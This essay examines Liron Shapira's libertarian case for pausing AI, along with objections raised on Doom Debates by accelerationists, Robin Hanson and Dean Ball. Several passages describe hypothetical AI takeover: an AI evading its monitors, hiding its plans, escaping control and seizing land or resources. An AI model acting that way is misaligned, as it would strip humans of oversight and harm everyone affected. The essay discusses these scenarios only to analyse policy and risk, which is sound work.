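# Liron Shapira's libertarian case for pausing AI, and the objections he met on Doom Debates

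## Shapira's position and the externality argument

Liron Shapira is a technology entrepreneur who hosts Doom Debates, a YouTube show and podcast on whether artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. He thinks it may well do so, and he wants governments to stop companies from building more capable systems. He also accepts the libertarian label, though libertarians normally have a strong presumption against that kind of government power. One argument that could reconcile these positions is that a developer who risks everyone's life imposes that risk on people who never agreed to it. Economists call this an externality, and many libertarians think the law may restrain people who impose large ones.

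Shapira says in *Liron Debunks The Most Common “AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments* (2025) that he has a computer science degree from Berkeley, has worked as a software engineer and has taken a startup through the accelerator Y Combinator. He began reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer warning of AI catastrophe, in 2007, and agrees with about 95% of Yudkowsky's writing. When he gave the interview *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?* in December 2023, he was running a counseling company, Relationship Hero, and investing in other startups. He also volunteers with PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Shapira said in *Why I'm Scared GPT-9 Will Murder Me* (2025) that he protested outside OpenAI's offices in May 2024 with a crowd closer to a dozen people than a hundred, and that the biggest turnout he had managed before that was about 45.

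Shapira's P(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a catastrophe of similar scale, is 50%. In 2023 and 2024 he tied that figure to 2040, but by June 2026 he had moved the year to 2050, according to his *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*. He defines doom as the permanent loss of more than 99% of the value the future could have held, which is slightly broader than everyone dying. The number is deliberately rough. In 2023 he gave a range of 10 to 90% around it, and he doesn't object to any two-digit estimate. He says 50% partly to show how overconfident he finds people who say 0.01%. The libertarian argument depends little on the exact figure, because an extinction risk of even 1% is enough to start it.

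The evidence that Shapira is a libertarian is thin. On June 16, 2026, days after the US government forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its model Claude Fable, he appeared on a livestream with Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Labenz described Shapira's background as that of a "techno-optimist libertarian," and Shapira answered "Totally" without elaborating. The techno-optimist half is easy to confirm, since he maintains an app with thousands of daily users with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and says he'd be "bummed" to stop here. The evidence for the libertarian half is a few scattered remarks. In a question-and-answer stream in spring 2026, for example, he said that he would want someone to monitor data centers and that the idea felt "icky as hell." He doesn't argue from a theory of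 what government may and may not do.

### What he would pause

Shapira defines a pause as a halt to making frontier AI more capable, while existing models, including Claude Fable, the older Claude Opus and ChatGPT, stay in use. Theoretical work would also continue, and its results would determine when the pause ends. Shapira wants a method for working out what a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than all of humanity at nearly every mental task) is trying to do and what stable state it would settle into. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, used to study such questions, and Shapira considers them badly neglected.

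The line between permitted and forbidden research is unclear. In the spring stream, a viewer asked whether labs that couldn't do large training runs might develop a more docile kind of advanced AI. Shapira replied that he would want to ban frontier research as well. He thinks a present-day laptop could run something much smarter than Einstein if somebody found the right algorithm, so a cap on training runs alone would leave that dangerous discovery legal.

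This belief ought to bother a libertarian. Inspectors can find data centers, which are huge and use a lot of power, but laptops are in everyone's home. When another viewer worried about a surveillance state, Shapira answered, following Yudkowsky, that controls on nuclear weapons haven't produced one. But a bomb needs traceable material, and by his own account a superintelligence may eventually not. In *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, a discussion with a journalist and her readers, Shapira said he expects regulators to have something big enough to inspect for only a few more years.

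Shapira first makes a more modest request, that governments "get ready to pause." He argues that because nobody knows where the point of no return lies, governments should build the means of stopping before they agree on when to stop. He told Berlinski that a pause button was the "least insane" policy he had come across, and that he personally would press it today. People with very different P(doom)s could support preparation, which Shapira has called his favorite policy proposal. He told Labenz that policy is "not even my wheelhouse." He also doubts that anything realistic, including a pause, would bring his P(doom) below 30%.

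Prakash Narayanan, who was hosting the June livestream with Labenz, argued that a pause would cause a depression because companies were about to spend $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion on AI infrastructure, and only rapid growth could repay it. Shapira disagreed, saying that businesses have barely begun to use the models they have and that those uses could justify the investment. He conceded to his own viewers, though, that a pause would have a "giant cost," including a slower economy and slower progress against cancer.

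*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* makes this argument against everyone who claims to favor all technology except AI. If AI comes to drive nearly all growth, halting it would amount to halting technology in general, much as pausing electricity in 1880 would have. I think this is more awkward for a techno-optimist than for a libertarian. A libertarian doesn't have to show that a restriction makes people richer, only that the restricted activity violates somebody's rights.

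### The Icarus graph

Shapira pictures the future as a line that he names after Icarus. The line climbs as each new model makes life better, until AI systems steer events better than people do. Then people lose control and the line drops. Shapira insists that nobody can predict the drop by extrapolating the climb. He expects it to follow from a change in kind, like the arrival of GPT-4 or of agents that write software unaided, but larger.

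The graph has no natural stopping point, because each step up looks like the one before it, which went well. The old story of the turkey that trusts the farmer more with each feeding came up on Labenz's livestream. In Shapira's version, the turkey's life also gets better every day.

Shapira admits that three years earlier he would have said the prudent time to pause was then, and that the gamble of continuing has paid off since. If the advice to stop applies equally at every stage of AI progress, it can't be used to identify the stage that matters. He answers that the gamble changes as it goes on, because each gain brings closer the breakthrough after which AI takes over AI research, leaving less time in which anyone could still pause.

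Those past successes could also mean that society works like a thermostat, correcting itself before disaster in ways its members don't notice. Shapira responds with a story from when he was seven. Automatic doors had always opened for him, so he ran at a grocery store's exit as fast as he could, hit the doors and set off the alarm. A safeguard that works under the conditions people have tried can fail under others. The story doesn't establish whether AI falls outside the tried conditions, and for that Shapira relies on his claim that people will lose control.

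For a libertarian, the important feature of the graph is that prices don't reflect the danger. Customers want the next model, developers profit from selling it, and nobody has an injury to complain about until the drop. When a viewer suggested that capitalism wouldn't arrive at a safe design if cutting corners were cheaper, Shapira agreed and brought up leaded gasoline, half-remembering a story about an executive who poisoned himself. Leaded gasoline is a standard example of an externality, since drivers got the benefit and everyone else breathed the lead. Shapira used it instead to show that companies sometimes act against their own interests.

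### From consent to restraint in advance

That is about as close as he comes to the externality argument in his policy interviews. His own case is prudential. He argues that the danger is enormous and nobody has a good reason to feel confident, so people should coordinate and stop. The libertarian version below is a reconstruction, drawn mostly from Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky.

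1. People may use force to stop someone from harming others without their consent.
2. Imposing a serious risk on others without their consent can count as harming them.
3. Usually the law can wait for the damage. Victims sue, and the prospect of paying makes people careful. This duty to pay afterward is liability.
4. After extinction nobody can sue, and a company would run out of money long before it had paid for a catastrophe of that size.
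5. So where the risk is extinction, restraint has to come first.

The claim that needs defending is that imposing a risk on someone can itself wrong them. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger's head has wronged the stranger even if the chamber is empty. Soares argues in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* that a person who keeps the winnings from a huge gamble and leaves the losses to others is committing "theft with extra steps." His everyday example is a neighbor whose factory fills the air with lead dust. A common libertarian answer is to charge the neighbor for the damage, so that he will switch to another metal if the charge is high enough.

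Billing people for the damage they cause works only if they can pay. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested, so any damage beyond the company's assets falls on somebody else. Soares calls this a subsidy to risk. Insurance normally solves this problem. Suppose a hundred people each run a 1% risk of doing damage worth ten times their wealth. On average, one of them will do that damage, and if each puts a tenth of their wealth into a pool, the pool covers the loss.

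Extinction is a tail risk, an unlikely harm so large that no company could pay for it. Insurance does not help either, because an insurer would never have to pay a claim for the end of the world and so would sell a developer cover for almost nothing. The physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball discussed liability, among other remedies, in a debate that Shapira hosted, which also appeared as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Liability takes effect only after the harm, which is too late in the case of extinction.

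Round numbers can illustrate the size of the gap. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, together they are worth $80,000 trillion. A project with a 1% chance of killing everyone then carries an expected loss of $800 trillion, or $100,000 per person. If the company running the project is worth $1 trillion, its owners' expected loss on the company is 1% of that, or $10 billion. A product with an expected profit of $50 billion therefore looks excellent to them, although the expected loss to everyone is 80,000 times the loss on their company.

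The owners and engineers would die too, but this adds less to the expected loss than it seems to. Ten thousand employees, at $10 million each, raise it by $1 billion. A bigger problem is that the example leaves out the benefits of AI to everyone else. Inventors capture only part of the good that an invention does, so strangers would share the gains from AI as well as the danger. If advanced AI were worth more than $100,000 to the average person, the 1% risk would pass a simple cost-benefit test. The example explains why a company's own incentives can't determine whether the risk is acceptable, but it can't establish that a pause is worth the lost benefits. To argue for that, the libertarian has to appeal to consent, on the grounds that people have a right to refuse a gamble even if it would be good for them on average, and nobody has asked whether they accept this one.

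### Apocalypse insurance

Soares's proposal is the fullest written version of this reasoning. Developers would have to buy "apocalypse insurance," which would pay every person whose life they put at risk. Unlike ordinary insurance, it would pay out before the disaster, so developers would really be buying permission to impose the risk. Soares compares this to planes flying over your house, which have a tiny chance of killing you. A strict libertarian could charge the airlines a tiny sum for that risk.

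The scheme leads to a price rather than directly to a ban because libertarians object to risks imposed without consent, and people often accept risks for money. A flat ban would forbid even a deal that everyone wanted. For any sizable risk, though, the price has the same effect as a ban. In the illustration above, a company that handed over its entire $1 trillion could pay for an extinction risk of one in 80,000. For a 1% risk, it would owe several times what the whole world produces in a year. Soares accepts that developers who can't pay should shut down.

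Soares is vaguer on whether people may refuse the money. If they may, one holdout among eight billion can veto the project, and the price is in effect a ban. If they may not, some authority sets the figure and everyone has to take it, which looks more like compulsory purchase of land than like trade. Soares says he isn't offering a complete scheme, and he lists other gaps, such as how to count unborn people and whether developers may borrow against wealth their AI would create. To measure the risk, he suggests large prediction markets, where traders bet real money on future events. But a trader who bets on extinction can never collect, so such a market would have the same defect as the insurance policy.

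Soares doesn't expect governments or anyone else to adopt the idea. He advocates a worldwide shutdown enforced by states, because states are the tools that exist. Shapira likewise wants an international treaty backed by force. This reliance on state force is uncomfortable for libertarians, and Yudkowsky addresses it directly in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He starts from the lesson that all government rests on violence, then distinguishes two forms of violence, though he expects fellow libertarians to roll their eyes.

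### The missing threshold

Almost everything people do puts somebody else at risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and a wood stove can burn down the house next door. If imposing any risk without consent counted as aggression, libertarians would have to forbid most ordinary activities. Soares mostly avoids this problem because he would charge people less for smaller risks, and he grants that some charges aren't worth collecting. A ban can't be scaled this way, so anyone who wants one has to say how much risk is too much.

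Shapira doesn't specify what level of risk would justify a pause. When Berlinski told him that odds of one in twenty should be enough to shut development down, he neither adopted nor disputed that figure. He has called the world's nuclear arsenals insane because he estimates that they have a 1% chance each year of sending humanity back to the Stone Age. This suggests a low tolerance for risk, but he was complaining rather than proposing a rule. He also wants development to stop before AI is capable enough to run away, though he says nobody knows what level of capability that is.

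In practice Shapira uses a different standard. He says nobody has a good argument for feeling confident that superintelligence won't kill everyone, and that the work should stop until somebody does. That puts the burden of proof on the developer and is close to prior approval, a rule that forbids building or releasing a product until a regulator accepts evidence that it is safe. Libertarians usually place the burden on whoever wants to restrict, and for good reason, since few inventors could have proved in advance that their inventions were harmless. They might reverse it for exceptionally large risks, but then they would again need to set a threshold for how large.

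The externality remains even if P(doom) is low. At 0.01%, the sort of estimate Shapira considers indefensible, the expected loss in the illustration is still $8 trillion, eight times the value of the company. That is $1,000 per person, which many people might accept in exchange for what AI could do for them, but others would refuse.

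## Accelerationists and free-market thinkers who reject the risk

A person can fully accept the libertarian view of harm and still oppose a pause because they think AI is unlikely to do harm on the scale Shapira fears. Most of the accelerationists and free-market thinkers who have debated him argue this way, and few of them claim that companies should be free to endanger strangers.

### Competition against control

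Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement holding that faster technological progress, including in AI, is nearly always best for humanity. It grew out of audio conversations on Twitter (now X) among pseudonymous users, including Bayeslord and Beff Jezos (the physicist Guillaume Verdon). In September 2023, nine months before starting Doom Debates, Shapira debated Bayeslord, Verdon and other e/acc supporters on X. He rereleased the nearly four-hour recording in December 2025 as *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army*.

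Jezos had described the movement's politics that March, in a conversation that diyhpl.us transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He said the founders bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety advocates and a wider "hallmonitor complex" of people who "seek to control our lives" and hold civilization back. The founders wanted civilization to advance, and they believed competition and capitalism drive that advance. Defenders of free markets have long argued similarly that competing firms can try many inventions and drop the failures, whereas a regulator has to guess which ones will turn out well. This kind of trial and error works only if people survive the failures.

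In his notes to the rerelease, Shapira says e/acc supporters think superintelligence is unlikely to doom humanity because doom would be "an illegal exception to the rule" that accelerating technology always has the highest expected value. He is not a neutral source, since the same notes call Jezos too chicken to debate him again. If his summary is fair, though, e/acc supporters infer from the record of earlier technologies that AI is safe. Shapira answers that inference with his Icarus graph.

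The debate seems to have been mostly technical. Shapira's chapter list includes self-improving AI, chaos theory and a ten-megabyte AI virus, and it ends with "Why Liron is 'e/acc at Heart.'" No chapter title mentions government, law or consent. The e/acc supporters therefore mainly dispute his estimate of the risk. Their contempt for hall monitors is consistent with this, though it sounds like a rejection of restraint in general. People resent hall monitors for policing harmless behavior, and the two sides disagree about whether AI is harmless.

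### Hanson's growth trends

The economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky in 2008 about "foom," a scenario in which one AI rapidly improves itself until nobody can stop it. He took up the subject again with Shapira in July 2024. Hanson's P(doom) is below 1%, and Shapira, in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, sets out how he arrives at it. Seven things would all have to happen:

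1. A weak system improves itself by many orders of magnitude.
2. People fail to notice and stop it.
3. Its new abilities cover many fields.
4. It has goals and acts on them.
5. It stops obeying its owners.
6. Its values drift from those of its creators.
7. No other AI notices and opposes it.

If each has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance of all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%.

The result depends heavily on the events being independent. Shapira objected that an AI which had improved that much and had hostile goals would probably have evaded its monitors too. If the first event has a 50% chance, and each later one has a 90% chance once those before it have happened, the chance of all seven is about 27%. Shapira also pointed out that anyone can use the same method to make a safe outcome look improbable, by requiring excellent security at the labs, well-timed action by regulators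 and so on. Hanson replied, reasonably, that Shapira would have to name the underlying event that makes the seven occur together. For Shapira that event is the arrival of a mind vastly more intelligent than any human, but Hanson doubts that intelligence is a single thing that one mind could have so much more of.

Hanson prefers to extrapolate from economic history, in which long periods of roughly exponential growth end in sudden jumps to a faster rate. According to Shapira, Hanson expects another jump that would cut the world economy's doubling time from 15 years to two months. But Hanson expects the whole world economy to speed up together. Small parts of it rarely outgrow the rest for long, he said, and they grow mainly by trading with everyone else. On this view, an AI company would get rich by making its customers and suppliers richer as well.

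Shapira replied that "the world" in this argument means humans. Apes didn't share in human growth, and horses shared in it only until engines replaced them. People stay in one economy because they are useful to each other and care about each other, and he expects neither to be true of a superintelligence and humanity.

Hanson also opposes acting early. He said in 2024 that AI might take a century to do most jobs, and that he would pay closer attention if automation sped up sharply. He thinks people fix most technologies by testing concrete versions and seeing what goes wrong, and that an abstract idea of future AI gives them little to test. He expected a change in the growth rate to unfold over perhaps five years, not a weekend. Shapira compared waiting for such a change to tigers waiting for the Industrial Revolution before they adapt, when they had only decades and evolution needs hundreds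 of thousands of years to change a species.

Hanson had a good answer: other species had no councils to watch for threats and report them to an enforcement agency. But human institutions are slow too. An economy that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, and many legislatures take longer than that to pass a major law. Even if Hanson is right about growth, a government that waits for the acceleration to show up in the data may have very little time to respond.

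### Would AIs stay under the law?

Hanson thinks people already live among superintelligences, namely corporations. A corporation knows far more than any customer about marketing and product design, and it may use that knowledge to sell bad products or fill bad jobs. People cope because corporations compete for them, just as politicians compete for votes. Hanson expects that billions of AIs with similar abilities will also keep each other in check.

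Shapira answered that a corporation can't think much better than its human employees, and that it behaves partly because it expects others to push back. A superintelligence might know that humans wanted to stop it but no longer could. This answer deals better with one dominant AI than with billions of rivals. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, Shapira argues that the winners among many rivals would be whichever AIs put everything into surviving and copying themselves. Such competition could keep any AI from dominating the others and still leave nothing for humans.

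Hanson's other protection is law. He said travelers look at a place's crime rate and whether they could sue for damages, not at whether the locals share their values. He wants humans and AIs to share legal, financial and employment systems, because AIs with separate institutions would have fewer ties to people. Shapira brought up his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland. Hanson conceded that laws can change suddenly, but said this matters more to someone moving to a country than to a visitor, and that even a week in Germany in 1935 might have been fine. But humanity can't leave as a visitor can. Shapira wrote afterward that he had meant Poland to stand for the whole world.

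A better defense of shared law than the one about travelers is that AIs would presumably need courts for their dealings with each other, and a court that lets the strong rob one group gives every other group reason to worry. But the Nazi period counts against this defense too, because it showed that a legal system can exclude one group and keep working for the rest. German courts went on enforcing ordinary contracts while the state was taking Jews' property.

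Hanson would still hold developers responsible. *Foom Liability* proposes strict liability for runaway AI, under which a developer pays for damage even if it was careful. Courts already apply this rule to dynamite and pet tigers. Hanson would add punitive damages to make up for harms that go unpenalized, and require insurance where the harm could exceed the developer's wealth. He also expects many near misses for every extreme disaster, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails, so courts could punish developers while people were still alive to sue.

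The idea was partly a response to calls for a pause. A LessWrong post also titled *Foom Liability* says its author first thought the scheme would nearly ban AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at most mental work). He came to see liability as a modest improvement on a pause, with the most ambitious labs insuring against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Even $100 billion would cover almost none of the loss in an extinction, so the scheme depends on a smaller accident coming first. Hanson accepts that people should answer for the dangers they create, but he disputes how large this danger is and whether the law needs to stop anyone in advance.

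### Opponents who grant more of the danger

In May 2026, Doom Debates released two debates with accelerationists whose views of the danger are closer to Shapira's. Lumpenspace, a pseudonymous writer, put the chance that no biological humans will remain at about 30%, probably within two generations. That is nearer to Shapira's 50% than to Hanson's 1%. But Lumpenspace is fine with AI "superseding" people, because he thinks a higher intelligence would never choose boring goals or leave the universe without value. He told Shapira that it would be mean to hobble something capable of greater beauty than humans, and asked whether Shapira would have liked Cro-Magnons to align modern humans.

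Lumpenspace argues for the AI's freedom, accepts a substantial chance that AI will replace humans, and denies that this would be a harm. A libertarian would first want to know how the humans disappear. If people have fewer children, or choose to become digital, nobody has violated their rights. If something kills them, the beauty of whatever comes next does not justify it. Shapira calls himself a transhumanist and could accept non-human descendants, but he thinks people who argue as Lumpenspace does end up endorsing whatever happens to win. Lumpenspace's position comes closer to rejecting the libertarian principle than anything Hanson says, since it leaves no obvious role for the consent of the people being replaced.

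Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who leads the decentralized AI project SingularityNET, agreed that superintelligence could kill everyone. He gave his P(doom) as "π percent" because he thinks nobody can estimate it rationally. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira offered him an imaginary dial that would halve everyone's time to their next breakthrough. Goertzel would turn it, because he expects his own group to reach AGI before big tech companies or the Chinese government. Speeding everyone up equally doesn't change who wins, so his answer reassures only people who share his confidence that he is ahead.

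Goertzel is not a libertarian. He described his younger self as an "anarcho-socialist" who was annoyed by the libertarians on a futurist mailing list. One of them, a friend he later hired, thought every molecule of air should carry a barcode so that only people who could pay would breathe it. Goertzel now calls himself "more d/acc than e/acc." D/acc favors decentralized and defensive technology over accelerating all technology.

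His distrust of governments would still appeal to many libertarians. He thinks the most dangerous period will fall between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when people will try to use AGI for their own ends. He asked whether Shapira would be more afraid of many groups around the world having AGI or of Trump, Xi and Putin each controlling one. He thought a benevolent democratic world government that set the pace of development was science fiction. A successful pause would keep AGI away from all three leaders as well, so his objection depends on the pause failing.

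Shapira also read Goertzel a line Goertzel wrote in 2010, which said that people who avoid building beneficial AGI over speculative fears are killing his grandmother, because AGI could cure disease. Libertarians don't usually count failing to invent a cure as killing, but a government that forbids someone else to develop one is using force and needs a justification. Goertzel doesn't dispute that people may defend themselves against a serious risk, but he thinks a pause is unachievable and that AGI built by the right people would lower the risk of extinction.

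### The farmer and the Buy button

On the June 2026 livestream with Labenz, Prakash Narayanan agreed with Shapira that AI would become enormously powerful, but asked why it mattered whether humans stayed in control. He estimated that about half of humanity lives by near-subsistence farming or running small shops. He asked what a farmer in Uganda who got his first smartphone two years ago would lose if AI took control, since that farmer has very little control over the world now.

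Shapira answered that the farmer is safe partly because he is far away, and no American has a button that harvests the atoms of his land and deposits $1,000 in a bank account. Narayanan said that Americans do have such a button, Amazon's Buy button. Pressing it sets off a chain of hundreds of companies that supply fertilizer, mill and ship, and somebody in Uganda harvests cotton. He argued that distant buyers already have power over the farmer and haven't destroyed him, and he thought it would make little difference if the buyer were an AI.

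Shapira recognized this as an appeal to Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if making it means giving up less of other goods than another producer would have to. Because producers nearly always differ in how much they give up, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

Suppose that in a day an AI can make 100 machine parts or grow 100 sacks of cotton, while the farmer can make a tenth of a part or grow one sack. To grow a sack, the AI gives up one part and the farmer gives up a tenth of a part. If the farmer trades the AI a sack for half a part, the AI keeps half a part more than if it had grown the sack itself, and the farmer gets five times what he could have made himself. The AI gains from trading for his cotton even though it can grow a hundred times as much in a day.

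This proves that both of them do better by trading than by having nothing to do with each other, but not that the AI does better by trading than by taking the land. Suppose spare machines could grow 50 sacks of cotton a day there. The AI would otherwise have to give up 50 parts to get that cotton, while the trade saves it half a part. Trading is therefore better for the AI only if it would have to give up more than 49.5 parts a day to seize and hold the land. Nor does it follow that the farmer can make a living, since half a part may not buy enough food.

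Shapira made the same point more briefly when he said that a button called Harvest the Atoms "would be a better button if we had it." He told Narayanan that markets have many preconditions, and that people decide where cows live rather than letting them buy turf. The United States leaves Uganda alone because the land isn't worth the trouble of taking and because Americans believe in sovereignty and moral rights. An AI might value the land more and not share those beliefs. It might also kill people without seizing anything. In an example Shapira took from Yudkowsky, an AI covers the planet with factories for space probes and runs them so hot that the oceans boil. A farmer could keep the title to his land and still die from the AI's waste heat, which is an ordinary externality.

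Narayanan repeated that the farmer had little control to lose, and said that losing it would matter mainly to people like the leaders of big tech firms. This confuses influence over the world with control over one's own property. The farmer has no say in what Amazon does, but he can refuse to sell his cotton, and he can keep his farm if he dislikes the price. This power to refuse, which a cow lacks, makes a sale different from a theft, and libertarians care about it more than almost anything else.

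Cows are an imperfect comparison because, unlike people, they can't make contracts. Uganda's history is a closer one. Britain declared Uganda a protectorate in 1894, even though its people could trade. Colonial officials then wanted cotton for export and relied on Ugandan farmers to grow it, so the farmers' labor still had some value to the British. Shapira expects human thinking to become worthless next to AI, and machines that can "manipulate atoms really well" would not need human manual labor for long.

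Labenz then turned the conversation to how quickly this might happen, so Narayanan never explained why an AI would keep buying things once it could take them. He assumed it would pay for the farm and didn't claim it would be entitled to it, so his disagreement with Shapira is about the risk.

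## Dean Ball against prior approval: the November 2025 debate

Like Hanson, Dean Ball thinks AI is very unlikely to kill everyone. But most of his case against a ban is about what happens when a government gets the power to approve technology, and much of it would apply even if the danger were greater. He made this case on Doom Debates in November 2025 against Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The institute had just called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it.

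Ball had been the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and had since joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. That September he described himself to the careers organization 80,000 Hours as "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist." Shapira remarked afterward, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, that Ball "didn't go full libertarian" on the FDA, the US drug regulator.

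### From a ban to a license

Ball first objected that nobody could define superintelligence in a statute without banning useful systems. He imagined a future GPT-7 that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, speeds up science and writes code better than any human. He expected something like it by about 2030 and didn't think it inherently dangerous, but a ban on superintelligence could easily cover it.

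Tegmark replied that the law needn't mention superintelligence. It would list harms society won't accept, such as overthrowing the US government or teaching terrorists to make bioweapons, and a developer would have to persuade independent experts that its system won't cause them. A translation program would face almost no requirements. Before building a nuclear reactor, he said, a company must calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years, and it can choose any design that meets the target.

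This is prior approval, and Ball pointed out that Tegmark had replaced a ban with a license. The two would have much the same effect on superintelligence, because Tegmark thinks no company could make the safety case today and would happily wait 20 years. For everything else, his scheme is much milder than Shapira's pause, since he wants to develop AI tools that people can control at full speed.

Ball doubted that a developer could make such a case for a very general system. He said aviation regulators ask whether the metal in a turbine blade meets a standard, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. He couldn't see what the equivalent standard would be for a system that can do almost anything. If somebody did write a good test, he thought the labs would probably run it without a law requiring it.

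Tegmark wanted developers to carry the burden of proof because a product can cause harm that nobody foresaw. His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He described it as an American disaster, but US regulators had not approved the drug for sale at the time. The real history supports his case better, since the country that withheld approval escaped most of the harm. Still, a drug company can test a drug on a few people before millions take it, whereas if an AI escapes control during its first trial, there may be no chance to run another. The reactor comparison has a similar weakness, because engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail but no such records for a superintelligence.

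The problem of definition remained after the debate. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a pause on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI, would forbid using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline. Tegmark's list of harms doesn't settle this, since a lab could do such work for years before any of those harms occurred.

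Ball also argued that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building large parts of it and studying them in a constrained setting. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do that, and it would have a monopoly, perhaps as a global cartel of governments. Tegmark never answered this directly, but he pointed out that scientists need special facilities and permission to study dangerous pathogens, and that he can't start plutonium research at MIT just by promising to be careful. Many labs hold permits for pathogens, so requiring permission needn't create a monopoly. Plutonium research is closer to the monopoly Ball fears, because governments have kept most of the dangerous work for themselves.

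### Capture, lock-in and tyranny

Regulatory capture usually means that regulated companies come to control their regulator. That could happen with AI too. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) suggests that industry and government may settle on a body like FINRA, through which American brokerage firms police themselves. Ball was more worried about capture by people who stand to lose if AI succeeds. If the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, he said, GPT-7 would pass unanimously, and the law wouldn't much concern him, though he still wouldn't support it. But a board that included union representatives and was told to consider jobs and vaguer dangers might block the same model.

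Tegmark agreed that this could happen. He said people had signed his institute's statement for very different reasons. A former chairman of the Joint Chiefs feared losing control of AI, while Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders feared that workers would end up living on handouts. Tegmark proposed starting with a single light requirement, a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the US government.

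That is close to the Supreme Court law that Ball found tolerable, but it would be hard to keep it that narrow when many of its supporters want more. This matters particularly to libertarians because killing people violates their rights, while taking their customers by offering something cheaper does not. The externality argument supports a regulator that considers only deaths, but Ball expects democratic politics to produce one that also considers lost customers.

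Ball also complained that approval regimes lock in old assumptions. He said the FDA took shape when doctors thought a disease was much the same in everyone, so it asks for average results from large trials. But cancer differs from patient to patient, and he thought the FDA was badly suited to judging personalized treatments. Reform is difficult, he argued, because many people, including those who run the trials, depend on the present system. Tegmark asked whether he would close the agency. Ball wouldn't go that far and accepted that drugs need testing, but he thought computers and the internet had flourished without an equivalent.

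Tegmark agreed that people had sensibly learned from mistakes with fire and cars, but he argued that technology keeps getting more powerful and that at some point a single mistake is too many. Nobody proposes to sell hydrogen bombs in supermarkets and regulate them after a nuclear winter. Extinction is also irreversible, whereas legislators can repeal a bad approval rule, however slowly. This difference supports Tegmark's case only if the rule would prevent an extinction. If it would mostly delay medical treatments, the deaths of people waiting for them would be irreversible too.

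Ball's worst fear was tyranny. He described a society where a small group controls a powerful tool without real democratic legitimacy, a middle class lives off legal privileges, and a large underclass has little say over its own life. He thought this "very likely" and said that licensing and some other kinds of regulation would make it substantially more likely. He didn't explain how, but one possible reason is that a license keeps out competitors, which gives the officials who grant it and the companies that hold it reasons to protect each other.

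Tegmark thought the danger came from racing to superintelligence instead. After such a race, he said, nobody could earn a living, and everyone would depend on handouts from the government or a technology executive. Neither man showed which path was more likely to end in tyranny. Ball's objection is stronger against licensing than against a pause, because a license gives some people a system that others can't have, while a pause keeps it from everyone, provided governments obey it too.

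People across the political spectrum have since come to share some of Ball's fear. The federal government began deciding case by case which models companies could release, partly through export controls, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress called this "unprecedented and dangerous executive branch authority." In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Zvi argues that prior approval could still be good if it covered only the biggest models and followed formal procedures that were hard for officials to abuse.

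### Ball's alternative

Tegmark complained that US law regulates sandwiches more than superintelligence. Ball answered that the law regulates the restaurant but not the computers used to bring in the ham. He would let companies release new technology as long as they weren't reckless or grossly negligent. Victims would sue when something went wrong, as some already had over physical harm they blamed on chatbots. Companies and courts would gradually learn what works, and governments would later turn those lessons into standards. Ball thought this would take a decade or longer, and he answered "Maybe. Yes." when Tegmark asked whether the standards might come after superintelligence.

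Ball would control biological weapons at the point where software meets the physical world. An AI can design a virus, but somebody has to make it, so governments can require companies that synthesize DNA to screen their customers' orders. He admitted to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, that people can get around this. If companies screen every sequence longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), a customer can order pieces of 49 from several suppliers and join them. Intelligence agencies and disease surveillance would then have to catch what screening missed.

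If three barriers each stopped 95% of attempts independently, only about one attempt in 8,000 would get past them all. But an attacker clever enough to split the orders is probably better than average at avoiding the other two barriers, so the real success rate would be higher. The barriers would also work much better against a human with a virus than against a superintelligence, which might not need a DNA supplier at all.

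Where the law addresses AI companies directly, Ball prefers rules about the company to rules about each model. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes such a scheme, in which a developer is regulated once it spends a certain amount on AI research or computing power. Officials would not have to define a dangerous model, but they would still have to decide what the company must do.

Ball conceded the central point of the externality argument. Tegmark asked whom a company would pay if everyone were extinct, and Ball agreed that liability doesn't help in that case. He added that if a model helped cause a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the victims could bankrupt OpenAI and still not recover their losses. He called tail risks a classic case for policy beyond after-the-fact liability.

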